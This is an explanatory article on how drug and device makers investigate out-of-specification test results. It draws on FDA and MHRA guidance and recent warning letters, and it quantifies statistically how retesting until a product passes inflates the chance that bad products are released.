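The method is so precise that something almost certainly went wrong with the first test. Even so, the firm has not invalidated the 89.5, so the quality unit must still consider it and explain why the other evidence outweighs it. Invalidating a result requires evidence about the test, whereas releasing a batch despite a result that still stands requires evidence about the batch from a full investigation. If the firm concludes that the cause was unrelated to manufacturing, FDA also expects it to look for ways to prevent the undetected laboratory error from happening again.

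This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it works best when the method is precise and the retests are far from the limit. Readings of 89, 90 and 91 offer no comparable case for release. The answer also leaves in place the incentive criticized in the BioPharm International article, which is to blame the laboratory and end the investigation there.

### Investigating failures but not passes

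Laboratory mistakes can make tablets look stronger or weaker than they are. A firm investigates when a test fails, but it rarely has a reason to look for mistakes in a test that passed.

Suppose a firm makes 1,000 batches, of which 50 are too weak, and laboratory mistakes give the wrong result in 2 percent of tests. Then 19 of the 950 good batches will fail, along with 49 of the 50 weak ones. If the firm investigates all 68 failures perfectly, it will clear the 19 good batches, but it won't investigate the weak batch that passed.

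Real investigations are imperfect. If this firm blamed laboratory error for 34 of its failures, or half, it would be throwing out at least 15 correct results. In a better factory with only five weak batches, about 20 of 25 failures would be laboratory errors, so blaming the laboratory for half of them would miss some of its errors. The proportion of failures that a firm blames on its laboratory is therefore not enough to show abuse. One would also need to know how often the laboratory makes mistakes, which the firm could estimate by checking some of its passing tests as thoroughly as its failing ones.

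The same comparison helps with a single failure. Small irregularities are common in laboratory work, so an investigator who searches the records of a failed test may well find one. Suppose analysts let a solution stand slightly too long in one test out of five, with no effect on the result. Investigators could then wrongly blame the delay for about a fifth of all correct failures. If an irregularity is just as common in passing tests, it is poor evidence of what caused the failure. The investigator should also ask whether it could have moved the reading far enough, and in the right direction, to cause the failure.

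Some of FDA's requirements work against this bias, because a faulty method can also make passing results wrong. Laboratories may inject a reference standard at intervals during a series of tests to check that the chromatograph is working. If the standard gives a wrong reading, FDA says the laboratory should not use any data from the suspect period, including passing results. FDA also advises caution about assay results that are low but within the specification. In its letter to Intas, it objected that the firm's assessment of the extraction problem had not covered all its assay values, specifically those at the higher end of the specification.

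A firm that throws out failures too readily also distorts the evidence for later decisions. If a product's assay readings average 91 percent, with a standard deviation of one point, and the lower limit is 90 percent, about one reading in six should fail. If the firm attributes every failure to the laboratory, its records will show a process that never fails. It can then cite that history as a reason to release the next batch that has an unexplained result. Barr's record of past batches had a similar defect.

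### Warning letters from 2025 and 2026

Firms continue to dismiss failures on weak evidence, more than thirty years after the Barr decision. Active Cosmetics Manufacturing, in Orlando, released batches of skin products that had failed tests for microbes and then passed retests. FDA's *Active Cosmetics Manufacturing Inc* (2026) gives three examples. One batch contained *Staphylococcus aureus*, another contained *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the third failed the firm's test for total microbial count. The firm had not thoroughly investigated the causes. FDA told the firm that passing retests alone are not enough to invalidate a failure.

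A retest is particularly weak evidence in microbial testing because, as FDA pointed out, microbes do not spread evenly through a product. A second portion can be clean even though the first result was correct. In an assay of well-mixed powder, by contrast, two portions should contain the same proportion of the drug.

Liebel-Flarsheim, which makes sterile injectable drugs in North Carolina, dismissed failed tests for endotoxin, a bacterial substance that can cause fever when injected. For one lot, its investigators found no cause for the failure, then made new dilutions that passed. The firm blamed accidental contamination of the first dilution but could not identify its source. It gave the analyst extra training, although its investigation had found that the analyst was not the cause.

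FDA's *Liebel-Flarsheim Company LLC* (2025) also describes the firm's treatment of two other lots, which is harder to defend. The first retests confirmed the failures. Liebel-Flarsheim excluded those retests, saying that staff had not followed the procedure. It then made new dilutions, got passing results and invalidated the original failures. In one investigation it named "materials" as the most probable cause but did not test whether the materials would reproduce the failure. It released all of these batches in the United States.

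New dilutions that pass are some evidence that the old ones were contaminated. But each of these two lots had failed twice, and Liebel-Flarsheim found a reason to discard both failing results for each lot. The firm replied that it had followed its procedures and the regulations, and that its confirmatory tests were acceptable. FDA answered that such tests use small samples, can miss sporadic contamination and should not be the only basis for releasing a batch. At least 40 microbial tests on unfinished product had also exceeded the firm's action limits since 2022, which gave it further reason for concern.

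Intas also invalidated a low assay result for a batch it was using as a control. It blamed a "solution preparation error", although it had found the sample preparation satisfactory in its Phase I investigation. FDA wrote that the firm had no conclusive evidence of the error and had left the initial result out of its final report.

The largest count in these letters comes from FDA's *Spa De Soleil, Inc* (2026), which cites a California firm for inadequately investigating 51 unacceptable results between May 2024 and July 2025 from the water it used in its products. The firm resampled and retested for microbes until it had passing results, and kept using the water. The 51 also include chemical results, so 51 is not the number of failures the firm overturned by retesting.

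These letters can't show how common the practice is across the industry. FDA chooses which sites to inspect, and it sends warning letters only about significant violations, so the recipients are not a representative sample. A trade website, Pharma Now, counted 148 letters to regulated laboratories in 2025 and found that 50 of them, or 34 percent, cited a failure to investigate OOS results. Even if that tally is right, it covers only firms that received warning letters, and it would include firms like Absolutely Natural, which investigated badly but rejected the batch.

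Large totals from a single firm need the same care. *FDA Warning Letter*, a news item about a maker of active ingredients in Bangalore, reports about 1,500 laboratory incidents since 2023. The firm is apparently Cdymax, which failed to investigate OOS results adequately, according to *FDA warning letters target two firms in India for GMP violations* (Eglovitch, 2025). But the 1,500 incidents include other major analytical events as well as OOS results, and FDA did not find that the firm had wrongly dismissed all of them.

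The letters can also understate the problem, because inspectors may not see every failure. Managers at one contract laboratory said it had conducted only two investigations in two years, one for a product and one for water. FDA's *Microbiological Testing Consulting LLC* (2026) reports that a customer's records showed several more unacceptable results from the laboratory over that period. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes an FDA official who called out-of-specification (OOS) investigations "a huge issue", which suggests that inspectors often see the problem but does not give a rate.

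Better figures could come from the reviews that FDA now demands. In letters, FDA told Active Cosmetics, Liebel-Flarsheim, Rhyz and other firms to have an independent reviewer re-examine all their invalidated OOS results for a set period or group of products. The reviewer must decide whether the evidence of laboratory error was conclusive in each case. The reviews would show what proportion of each firm's invalidations were unsupported, though still only at firms that had received a letter.

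### The UK regulator's version

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) first published guidance on OOS results in August 2013, as a flow chart. MHRA's *Out of specification guidance* (2018), a post on the agency's inspection blog, says the main approach until then was to repeat a failed test twice and hope for two passes. MHRA calls that logic flawed. It prefers what it calls hypothesis testing, in which the laboratory proposes a specific cause and runs an experiment to check it. FDA's re-injection and extraction examples work the same way. By 2018, MHRA thought investigators had adopted the idea with "mixed success".

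MHRA's guidance page, *Out-of-specification investigations*, lists Phases Ia, Ib, II and III. *Out of Specification Guidance*, a summary by the consultancy PharmaLex, explains that Phase Ia is for obvious errors such as spills, power cuts and wrong instrument settings. In Phase Ib, the analyst and supervisor work through a checklist much like FDA's. According to *Handling of OOS Results in Europe*, MHRA agrees with FDA that an outlier test alone cannot justify rejecting a result, and it allows retesting of the original sample when nobody can find a cause.

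MHRA expects firms to track Phase Ia errors over time, even those that needed no further investigation. This tracking should reveal a laboratory that reports a spill whenever a batch is about to fail, provided its analysts also record spills in tests that pass.

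## What further testing is allowed, and when it must stop

When a laboratory review finds no clear error, the firm still has to decide what to do with the batch, and it often wants more data first. FDA's guidance on out-of-specification (OOS) results covers retesting and resampling, which produce new results, and averaging and outlier tests, which are applied to existing results. All of these have honest uses, but a firm can misuse any of them to get rid of a failure.

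### Retesting the original sample

To retest tablets, the analyst weighs out another portion of the powder prepared for the first test. For a liquid, the analyst takes another portion from the same container or from the same mixture of several containers. If the material was well mixed, a clearly different reading suggests a problem with the preparation or measurement. A retest therefore mainly checks the laboratory's work, and it provides no information about tablets that weren't in the sample. FDA gives a suspected instrument malfunction and a suspected dilution error as reasons to retest.

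The comparison also depends on using the same method, or one known to be at least as good. *FDA Warning Letter*, a trade news item, describes a company with cross-contamination in 22 lots. The company modified its analytical method and tested new preparations, which failed. It then switched to a new method that it had not validated, got passing results and released the lots without further investigation. An unvalidated method may give a pass only because it cannot detect the contaminant.

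### Taking new samples

Resampling can mean collecting new material from the batch or testing other units that the firm collected with the original sample. It can reveal that the original sample misrepresented the batch. But if the original sample fails and the new one passes, the first measurement may have been wrong, the first sample may have been bad, or the batch may be uneven, with weak tablets in one part of it. The passing result alone does not show which of these is true, and unevenness is a reason to reject the batch.

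FDA therefore bases the decision to resample on evidence about the sample. If portions of the same powder give widely varied results, and the firm has established that the analyst tested them correctly, the sample may have been prepared improperly. The firm should test the new sample by the same validated method as the old one. If its sampling method is inadequate, it must develop a better one and have the quality unit approve it. FDA also advises firms to collect enough material at the start to allow for additional tests, so they should seldom need to resample because they have run out of powder.

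Some laboratories dismiss failing results without evidence to justify doing so. FDAnews' *Contract Testing Lab Draws Warning Letter Over GMP Lapses* (2021) reports that Missouri Analytical Laboratories used resampling and retesting to invalidate out-of-specification results for an active ingredient without identifying a root cause.

Spa De Soleil, the California firm with 51 inadequately investigated results from its water, is a harder case because taking new samples is the only way to monitor a water system. FDA's *Spa De Soleil, Inc. MARCS-CMS 728508* (2026) describes how the firm resampled until it got passing results. After finding microbes, the firm also put certain valves on hold until they passed, but it could still draw water from other valves on the same system. FDA objected that microbes are not spread evenly through such a system, and that a result at any point can indicate the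 water quality of the whole system.

One clean sample is much weaker evidence than one contaminated sample. The firm's pipework had dead legs (sections where water stands still) and threaded fittings, which FDA said could foster biofilms (layers of microbes that cling to surfaces). A biofilm can release microbes irregularly, so a contaminated system will sometimes produce a clean sample. The firm had not identified the species it found, so it was harder to tell whether a later failure was the same contamination returning.

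A passing resample also comes from different water. If Monday's sample fails and Thursday's passes, the Thursday result may be accurate, but it is not evidence about product the firm made on Monday. Spa De Soleil's sampling schedule did not follow its production schedule, which made this problem worse. The firm told FDA that a review of past results had found no harm to product quality or safety, but it sent no supporting documents. FDA asked for a risk assessment of every lot still in US distribution or within its expiry date, and for a validation of the water system once the firm had corrected the system's design.

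### Averages

An average of several readings can be more accurate than any one of them, because random errors partly cancel out. In many assays, the analyst injects the same final solution into the chromatograph two or three times and averages the responses. FDA counts this as one test with one result. The written method must state the number of injections and how far their responses may differ. If they differ by more than that, the laboratory should not use the result.

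Suppose the lower limit is 90 percent and three injections correspond to 89.8, 90.6 and 90.3 percent, which average 90.2. If the spread is within the method's limits, the test passes, and the 89.8 does not make the result OOS. FDA clarified this in its 2022 revision. Lachman Consultants called the clarification the agency's first open recommendation to report a passing average when an individual reading could be OOS.

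Suppose the method calls for three separate portions of the powder, and these give the same three figures. FDA advises the firm to treat the average, 90.2, as an OOS result even though it is within the specification. It reasons that if all the readings are within the method's known variability, the passing ones are no more likely to be true than the failing one. It also cites the USP's principle that a product should meet its standard whenever anyone applies the official test.

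The first of these reasons would apply equally to the three injections. A better reason for the distinction is that repeated injections of one solution differ mainly because of the instrument, while separate preparations may also differ because of the material. Lachman Consultants expects firms to have the most trouble when a test involves both repeated injections and separate preparations.

FDA does not allow a firm to average the original failing result with results from later retests or resamples during an investigation, a practice Barr used. The firm may use averages only in the way the original test used them. It also may not average results when the test is meant to measure variation within the product, as a content uniformity test is.

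A case from July 2026 shows how averaging can override a failure. ABS Corporation, an animal drug maker in Omaha, Nebraska, got an out-of-specification result of 4.03 for one lot, according to FDA's *ABS Corporation MARCS-CMS 732115* (2026). (The public copy of the letter omits the property tested and its limits.) The firm then tested three bottles and got 4.49, 4.51 and 4.40, the last of which also failed. ABS averaged these three results to get 4.47 and released the lot. Including the original 4.03 would have lowered the average to 4.36, below the retest result that failed.

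ABS made a worse mistake than averaging the results. It released the lot even though its investigation had already traced the problem to production, where a reading had been out of specification and staff had not made the correction their instructions required. ABS therefore knew that the original failure was real, and no retests could have justified the release. It released another lot after the same omission, although a contract laboratory had confirmed the failure.

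ABS had also changed a specification to fit its results. When 17 samples taken during production of a tablet exceeded the upper assay limit, someone crossed out the limit in the batch record and wrote in a new one without documenting a reason. One sample, at 346.90 milligrams per tablet, exceeded even the new limit. Changing the limit has much the same effect as repeating the test until the product passes, since the tablets themselves stay the same. ABS promised to stop accepting averaged results, but FDA found its response inadequate, partly because the response did not address products already sold.

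### Outlier tests

An outlier test can show that one reading is unusually far from the others, but not why. The analyst may have made a mistake, or the material itself may vary. FDA says a firm should never simply assume that the test was at fault.

For biological assays, which vary a great deal, a firm may use an outlier test to omit an extreme reading from its calculations. Even here, the USP describes rejecting readings for their size alone, without looking for a cause, as "a procedure to be used sparingly". For chemical assays of well-mixed material, FDA follows the Barr ruling and does not let a firm invalidate a result with an outlier test, though the firm may still use the test to describe how far the result is from the rest. Outlier tests are not appropriate when the aim is to measure variation between tablets, because an extreme reading may accurately measure an unusual tablet.

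The firm must choose in advance the outlier test, its settings and the minimum number of results. Otherwise it could try several tests and keep whichever one removed the failing result. A minimum is needed because, with only three readings, two will often fall close together by chance and make the third look wrong.

### How many retests, and when they end

FDA wants firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure. It does not give a number, because the right one depends on how variable the method is. Two or three retests will give a very precise average if the method's standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, but if it is three points, even the average of seven retests will typically be off by about one point. FDA's best-known example uses seven retests, but the agency does not present seven as a standard.

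FDA also says that a firm should not adjust the number of retests based on the results, because a maximum alone would let the firm stop at the first pass. Once the planned retests are done, testing ends and the firm evaluates the batch. If the results are unsatisfactory, the firm must reject the batch or hold it pending further investigation.

Holding the batch could let the firm start testing again. FDA says departures from the procedure should be rare, and the firm must record and justify them. Before any extra retest, the firm should write a protocol that describes the tests and how it will handle the data, and the quality unit must approve it. This prevents the firm from deciding afterwards which results to count. But the quality unit is part of the firm, and the guidance sets no fixed limit on how many extensions it may approve.

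### Testing a batch the firm has rejected

Once a firm has rejected a batch, FDA sets no limit on further tests to find the cause. Retesting is restricted before then because a passing result would let the firm sell the product, so the firm has a reason to keep testing after a failure and stop after a pass. After rejection, a pass can no longer lead to a sale. An investigator can test tablets from every part of the production run, or deliberately repeat a suspected mistake to see whether it produces the same low reading. A long series of failures may help narrow down the cause.

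This freedom makes sense only if the rejection is final. If a passing result could reverse it, a firm could reject a batch in name only and then test for as long as it liked.

Testing to diagnose a failure is harder to separate from testing to release the batch while the batch is still awaiting a decision. Injecting a solution again is a diagnostic experiment, but if it reveals an instrument fault, the firm can invalidate the failure and perhaps sell the batch. The investigator should therefore name the suspected cause beforehand and say which results would count for or against it. Otherwise, the firm could keep running checks until one gave it an excuse to invalidate the failure.

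### Two sets of readings that average 90

In one of FDA's two examples of the danger of averages, a drug with a specification of 90 to 110 percent gives readings of 89, 90 and 91. The retests tend to confirm the failure. The average is exactly on the limit, so the true content is about as likely to be below it as above it. FDA also tells firms to consider whether a drug with a low result at release will become too weak before its expiry date. Firms must formulate a drug to contain at least 100 percent of the labelled amount, so a true value of 90 would suggest a production fault even though it passes.

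In the other set, an initial reading of 80 and further readings of 85 and 105 also average 90. That 25-point range is far wider than a typical chemical assay should produce from well-mixed powder. FDA says these results are highly variable, may not be reliable, and do not confirm the original failure. The analysts may have worked inconsistently, the powder may have been badly mixed, or the product may vary. If the firm can rule out mistakes in the analysis, this scatter could justify a new sample. It could not justify release, because nobody knows what the average of 90 represents.

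The readings of 89, 90 and 91 are close together and indicate a batch at the edge of its specification, while the readings of 80, 85 and 105 are too scattered to indicate any one value. Both sets average 90, so the average hides this difference, which is why FDA tells firms to judge the product on the individual results.

### One reading of 89.5 and seven near 99

The evidence in the batch's favour is much stronger in FDA's third example, in which a firm might release a batch despite an unexplained reading of 89.5. The seven retests average 99.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the original reading is almost 90 standard deviations below them, too far for random scatter to be a plausible explanation.

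But the retests all used the original sample, so they cannot show whether that sample represented the batch. This is why the production records and the batch's other tests matter in FDA's example.

In the example, the firm finds no error in the first test, the retests pass, and the firm may release the batch. This is consistent with FDA's statement that passing retests give a firm no scientific basis for invalidating a failure if it finds no error in the first test. The firm treats the 89.5 as valid but outweighed, so the result stays in the reports and the quality unit considers it when making its decision.

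The difference between invalidating and outweighing a failure matters even when the batch is sold either way. Suppose the next three batches each give one unexplained reading near 89 too. If the firm invalidates all four readings, its records will show four batches without a problem. If the readings stand, a reviewer can see that a supposedly rare laboratory mistake has happened four times in a row, and may start to doubt that it was a mistake.

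The distinction doesn't completely remove the tension. When the quality unit concludes that the 89.5 did not reflect the batch, it is in effect calling the result wrong, mainly because of the retests. Good production records and content uniformity would hardly be enough without them. So although passing retests cannot be used to invalidate a failure, they may be the strongest evidence against it. The USP principle is also hard to reconcile with this conclusion, because the 89.5 came from the official test and nobody has invalidated it. But FDA applies that principle to failing and passing results that are all within the method's known variability, and the 89.5 is far outside it.

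FDA allows release only when the firm has investigated fully and established that the failing result does not represent the batch, and it tells the quality unit to be cautious when in doubt. A firm that followed this example by running seven retests but skipped the production review would be relying on passing retests alone, which is not enough to justify release.

The example also implies, somewhat oddly, that a failing result far from the retest results can be easier to outweigh than one close to them. A reading of 89 is believable, and retests of 90 and 91 make it more so. A reading of 89.5 followed by seven near 99 is hard to believe, although somebody still has to look for the cause.

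### Retesting the design of a medical device

FDA's out-of-specification (OOS) guidance covers drugs, but device makers can misuse tests in the same ways. FDAnews' *FDA Warns Diagnostics Company for Validation, Testing Issues* (2010) reports that when MP Biomedicals' diagnostics division tested finished devices, it averaged OOS values or allowed staff to remove one. An inspector reviewed records for 30 phenylalanine kits and found that 17 had one OOS value out of three.

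Device makers must also test the design itself, a step called design verification, to show that it meets the requirements they set for it. Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a set of FDA training slides, gives the example of a portable device that must weigh 3 pounds, plus or minus 1 pound. A failure at this stage is more like a flaw in a drug's manufacturing process than a bad batch, because it casts doubt on every unit made to that design.

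FDA's current device quality rules, set out in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), took effect on February 2, 2026. They incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. The incorporated text has the force of law, according to FDA's *Program 7382.850*, the agency's instructions for device inspections. The design requirements apply to all devices in the higher-risk classes, II and III, and to some in class I, including those automated with software. A device is legally adulterated if its maker breaks any applicable rule.

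Clause 7.3.6 of the standard, which ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) reprints in a practical guide, covers verification. The firm must document a plan that includes test methods, acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, statistical techniques and the reasons for the sample size. It must also keep records of the results, conclusions and any necessary actions. According to the guide, the plan should also cover what the firm will do if the design does not meet the criteria. Unlike FDA's drug guidance, the clause does not call for a maximum number of repeats to be set in advance, and it does not mention testing into compliance.

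Suppose a firm plans to drop 30 handheld monitors from one metre and will pass the design only if all 30 survive, but the twelfth cracks.

If the firm then finds and documents that a clamp on the test fixture had slipped, so that the monitor fell from one and a half metres, it has a good case for invalidating the result, as it would after a documented laboratory error. The firm should repair the clamp and check the height of the other drops, because a monitor that survived a fall of only half a metre has not passed. If it can't establish those heights, it should repeat all 30 drops and keep the records of the abandoned run.

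If the fixture was sound, the firm may decide to make the casing thicker. Tartal explains that clause 7.3.9 requires the firm to review, verify or validate, and approve a design change before implementing it, and to evaluate its effect on the rest of the product. A thicker casing might survive the drop but make the monitor too heavy. The new drop test is the first test of the changed design, and the finding that the old design cracked remains true. Strengthening only the test monitors would not count as a design change, because test units should represent the final product.

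A change also has to be able to prevent the crack. A firm that changed the colour of a button and dropped 30 more monitors would just be repeating the old test. Small changes that sound more plausible are harder to judge. If a firm makes five of them and tests after each one, the final pass may be due to luck, and a reviewer who sees only the last test will not know about the earlier four.

Finally, the firm might find no fault, change nothing and drop another 30 monitors, all of which survive. If it then discards the first run, it is testing into compliance. Both the second run and the crack are evidence about the design, and the crack may reflect a weakness that affects only some units. The firm could legitimately investigate the broken monitor, or write a new plan for a larger test that counts the crack and states in advance how many failures are acceptable. It would have to justify that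 number by the risk to patients, not by the number of failures it already has.

Clause 7.3.6 does not expressly forbid the plain rerun, but it requires verification to follow "planned and documented arrangements", and the plan called for 30 survivors out of 30. The firm must also keep a design file, which, according to Tartal, contains or refers to records that show conformity with the design requirements. The firm's verification records would have to include the crack even if it put only the successful run in that file.

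## How repeated testing raises the chance of passing a bad product

A firm that drops 30 monitors, cracks one and then drops another 30 gives a weak design a second chance to pass. How much this raises the odds of passing depends on how likely the design is to pass a single test and how many times the firm is willing to repeat it.

Let p be the probability that a bad product passes one test, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, the product fails all of k tests with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case it passes at least once, and the probability of that is

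1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the chance of a false pass (a bad product that passes its test) when the firm will test up to k times and accept the first pass. Stopping at the first pass saves the firm some tests but does not change this probability.

### An assay repeated until it passes

Suppose a batch of tablets contains 89 percent of the labelled amount, the lower limit is 90, and the assay has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The batch passes a test only if the reading is at least one percentage point too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens in about 16 percent of tests. A firm that allows itself up to three tests has a 40 percent chance of a pass, and one that allows up to seven has a 70 percent chance. If the first test has failed, the chance that at least one of seven retests will pass is also 70 percent.

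The precision of the method makes a large difference. For the same tablets, the chance of at least one pass is:

| Standard deviation of the assay | One test | Up to three tests | Up to seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| 1 point | 16% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 points | 37% | 75% | 96% |

The chance of passing also depends on how far the product is from the limit. With a standard deviation of one point, tablets that contain only 87 percent have less than a 1 percent chance of passing at least once in seven tests. Repeated testing therefore mainly helps batches that are slightly too weak, unless the method is noisy. FDA wants firms to set a maximum number of retests in advance, which limits k.

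Repetition also makes a pass less informative. Suppose one batch in ten is weak, containing 89 percent, and the other nine are good enough to pass every time. If the firm tests each batch once, about 1.7 percent of the batches it releases will be weak. If it tests each batch up to seven times, the figure is 7.2 percent. If it retests without limit, it will eventually release every batch, so 10 percent of its released batches will be weak, the same as if it had never tested.

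The extra measurements do not cause this. If the written method had called for seven separate preparations and used their average, the 89 percent batch would average 90 or more only 0.4 percent of the time. (FDA would still object if one of the seven readings fell below 90.) Requiring all seven retests to pass, as under the "7 of 8" testimony in the Barr case, is much stricter. The 89 percent batch would pass all seven fewer than three times in a million, but a good batch at 91 percent would do so only 30 percent of the time. The testimony included no comparison of these two risks, and Pharmaceutical Technology finds little statistical justification for choosing seven over any other number. It adds that some companies run nine retests only so they can say they have improved on Barr.

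### Restarting a success-run test

A success-run test allows no failures. If the test has 59 trials and a product succeeds in each with probability 0.95, the product passes with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. A less reliable product is less likely to pass, and at 90 percent reliability the chance is 0.2 percent. Passing all 59 trials therefore supports a 95/95 claim, which means 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of units or trials succeed.

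The number 59 comes from the standard sample-size calculation for pass-fail tests with no failures, which Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* explains for general readers. The firm needs the smallest whole number n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05. Solving for n gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. Claiming 99 percent reliability at the same confidence requires 299 trials.

If the firm starts again whenever a unit fails, the product with 95 percent reliability has a 22 percent chance of passing within five attempts and a 39 percent chance within ten. Each failed attempt takes only about 17 trials on average if the firm stops at the first failure. A firm that kept going until it had a clean run would need about 21 attempts and 392 trials on average. The full record would include about 20 failures, roughly the 5 percent expected, but a report of only the last attempt would show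 59 successes in 59 trials.

The test also fails many good products. A product with 99 percent reliability fails only a fifth as often as the standard allows, yet it passes the 59-trial test only 55 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a product must fail no more than about once in 1,150 uses. These frequent false fails (good products that fail their tests) explain much of the pressure to retest. A manager who believes in the product can regard a rerun as correcting bad luck, and will often be right, since a second attempt raises the 99 percent product's chance of passing from 55 to 80 percent. But the manager doesn't know whether the product is 99 or 95 percent reliable, and a second attempt also nearly doubles the 95 percent product's chance, from 4.8 to 9.5 percent.

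### A second chance planned in advance

A firm can give a good product a second chance without giving up the 5 percent limit on false passes, provided it builds the second chance into the test. Suppose it adopts this rule before the first trial:

- Run 61 trials. If none fails, the product passes. If two or more fail, the product fails.
- If exactly one fails, run 61 more. The product passes only if all of these succeed.

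The product with 95 percent reliability gets through the first stage without a failure 4.38 percent of the time. It has exactly one failure 14.05 percent of the time (61 × 0.05 × 0.95^60), and in 4.38 percent of those cases it gets through the second stage without a failure. This adds 0.61 percentage points, so its total chance of passing is 4.99 percent. For the product with 99 percent reliability, the same calculation gives 54.2 percent plus 18.1 percent, or about 72 percent.

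The plan needs slightly longer stages than the original test. With 59 trials and then 59 more, the 95 percent product would pass 5.6 percent of the time, and with 60 and 60, 5.3 percent. Allowing a retest only after exactly one failure matters more than the extra trials. If the firm ran the second 61 trials after any number of failures in the first 61, the false-pass rate would rise to 8.6 percent.

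Industry has long used plans like this. ISO's *Double sampling plans by attributes with minimal sample sizes* (2017) gives tables of them for inspecting batches. Under each plan, the inspector accepts the batch after no failures, rejects it after two, and takes a second sample after exactly one. In the worked example, the inspector tests 66 items and, if needed, 39 more. A batch with 5 percent bad items passes 4.98 percent of the time, and one with 1 percent bad items passes 75 percent, so this plan is slightly better than 61 and 61. ISO calls the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk and the chance of a false fail the producer's risk, and an inspector chooses a plan by setting limits on both. The plans assume random samples that together make up no more than about a tenth of the batch.

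The firm could instead plan one larger test with some failures allowed. If it runs 93 trials and allows one failure, the 95 percent product still passes just under 5 percent of the time, while the 99 percent product passes 76 percent of the time. With 124 trials and two failures allowed, the 99 percent product passes 87 percent of the time. However, every product then needs more trials, including those that would have passed the short test.

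### Counting every run

Pooling, or counting the trials from all runs together, prevents the most serious abuse, which is presenting the last run as if it were the only one. Suppose a firm gets its clean run of 59 on the fifth attempt. If the four earlier attempts had about 17 trials and one failure each, the full record has four failures in about 127 trials. A 95/95 claim with four failures requires 181 trials, so the pooled record does not support the claim, even though the last run alone appears to.

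But pooling is not enough if the firm chooses its plan after seeing the data. Three plans each keep the false-pass rate below 5 percent: 59 trials with no failures allowed, 93 with one, and 124 with two. Suppose a firm starts with the first plan. If one trial fails, it says it is following the second plan and runs 34 more. If it needs to allow two failures, it moves to the third. The firm counts every trial, and the plan it reports would be valid if chosen in advance. Yet the 95 percent product passes 7.5 percent of the time if the firm is willing to extend once, and 9.3 percent if it is willing to extend twice.

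The 5 percent guarantee depends on what the firm would have done under every possible result. A firm that would have extended the test after a failure has a different stopping rule from one that would have stopped, even if both pass the first run. A firm therefore has to decide before testing when it will end the test and how the results will determine the outcome.

Researchers face the same problem when they keep collecting data until they have a significant result. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces criticism of this practice to the 1940s, when the mathematician William Feller saw it in research on extrasensory perception. The statistician Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The motive need not be dishonest. Dana Carney, the lead author of a well-known study of "power posing" that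 she later disavowed, recalled that her team tested about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. She said this had seemed like a way to save money. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56 percent admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

Some statisticians object that evidence should not depend on what the experimenter intended. One failure in 93 trials is the same data whether the firm planned 93 trials or extended a test of 59. Ramdas and colleagues grant that planned looks at the results do not affect a Bayesian analysis, which updates the analyst's prior beliefs with the data, if the analyst really held those beliefs beforehand. They warn that problems arise quickly with the default priors analysts often use instead. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of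 recent changes in statistical practice, similarly calls it folklore that Bayesian measures are immune to stopping rules, since this is true only under specific conditions. The objection concerns when to stop testing and does not justify leaving out failures, because a Bayesian analysis also has to use all the data.

FDA does not want firms to adjust the number of retests to the results. But Pharmaceutical Technology points out that the right number depends on how large a difference the retests have to detect, which the firm learns only from the failing result. If the limit is 95 percent, a reading of 89 is 6 points too low and a reading of 94.4 is only 0.6 points too low. Under the standard formula, detecting the smaller difference takes about a hundred times as many tests. The firm can avoid this problem by deciding in advance on the smallest shortfall that matters, or by using a method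 in which the number of tests varies but the rule for continuing stays the same.

### Corrections for repeated looks

In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated how repeated significance tests on accumulating data increase the chance of a false positive. A false positive in a clinical trial, where an ineffective treatment appears to work, is comparable to a bad product passing. McPherson published a two-page version for doctors in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports his main example, in which testing the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5 percent threshold raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent.

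Ten independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of passing a bad product, would give it about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once, much like the ten restarts of the success-run test. Ten looks at accumulating data raise the chance less because each look includes all the earlier results, which a lucky streak has to outweigh. Pooling the results removes about half of the inflation in this example.

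For the rest, McPherson's correction was a stricter threshold. If each of the ten looks uses 1.07 percent instead of 5, the overall false-positive rate returns to 5 percent. Researchers must specify the number and timing of the looks in advance. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced a more flexible method. Researchers decide beforehand how quickly to use up the permitted 5 percent as data accumulate, and can then vary when they look. According to Gluud and Thorlund, guidance from FDA and the European Medicines Agency endorsed such designs from 1998, provided researchers specify them in advance.

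The same approach works for restarts. A firm can make up to five attempts at a success-run test if each attempt is 90 trials long instead of 59. Over all five attempts, the 95 percent product then has a 4.8 percent chance of passing, and the 99 percent product has a 93 percent chance. The firm has to commit to the limit of five before it starts and report every attempt. The longer runs already allow for the earlier failures, so the firm isn't disregarding them.

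### Sequential tests

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald instead described a test with no fixed length. After every trial, the firm checks how much better one hypothesis explains the results than another.

Suppose the firm wants to distinguish a product with 99 percent reliability from one with 95 percent. It starts with a score of 1. A success is slightly more likely with the better product, so each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. A failure is five times as likely with the worse product, so each failure multiplies the score by 0.2. The firm passes the product if the score reaches 20 and fails it if the score drops to 0.1.

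With no failures, the product passes after 73 trials. Each failure adds about 39 to the number of successes needed, so a product needs 112 successes after one failure and 151 after two. A second failure within the first 24 trials ends the test, and the product fails. Under these limits, a product with a 95 percent success rate passes no more than 5 percent of the time, and one with a 99 percent success rate fails no more than 10 percent of the time.

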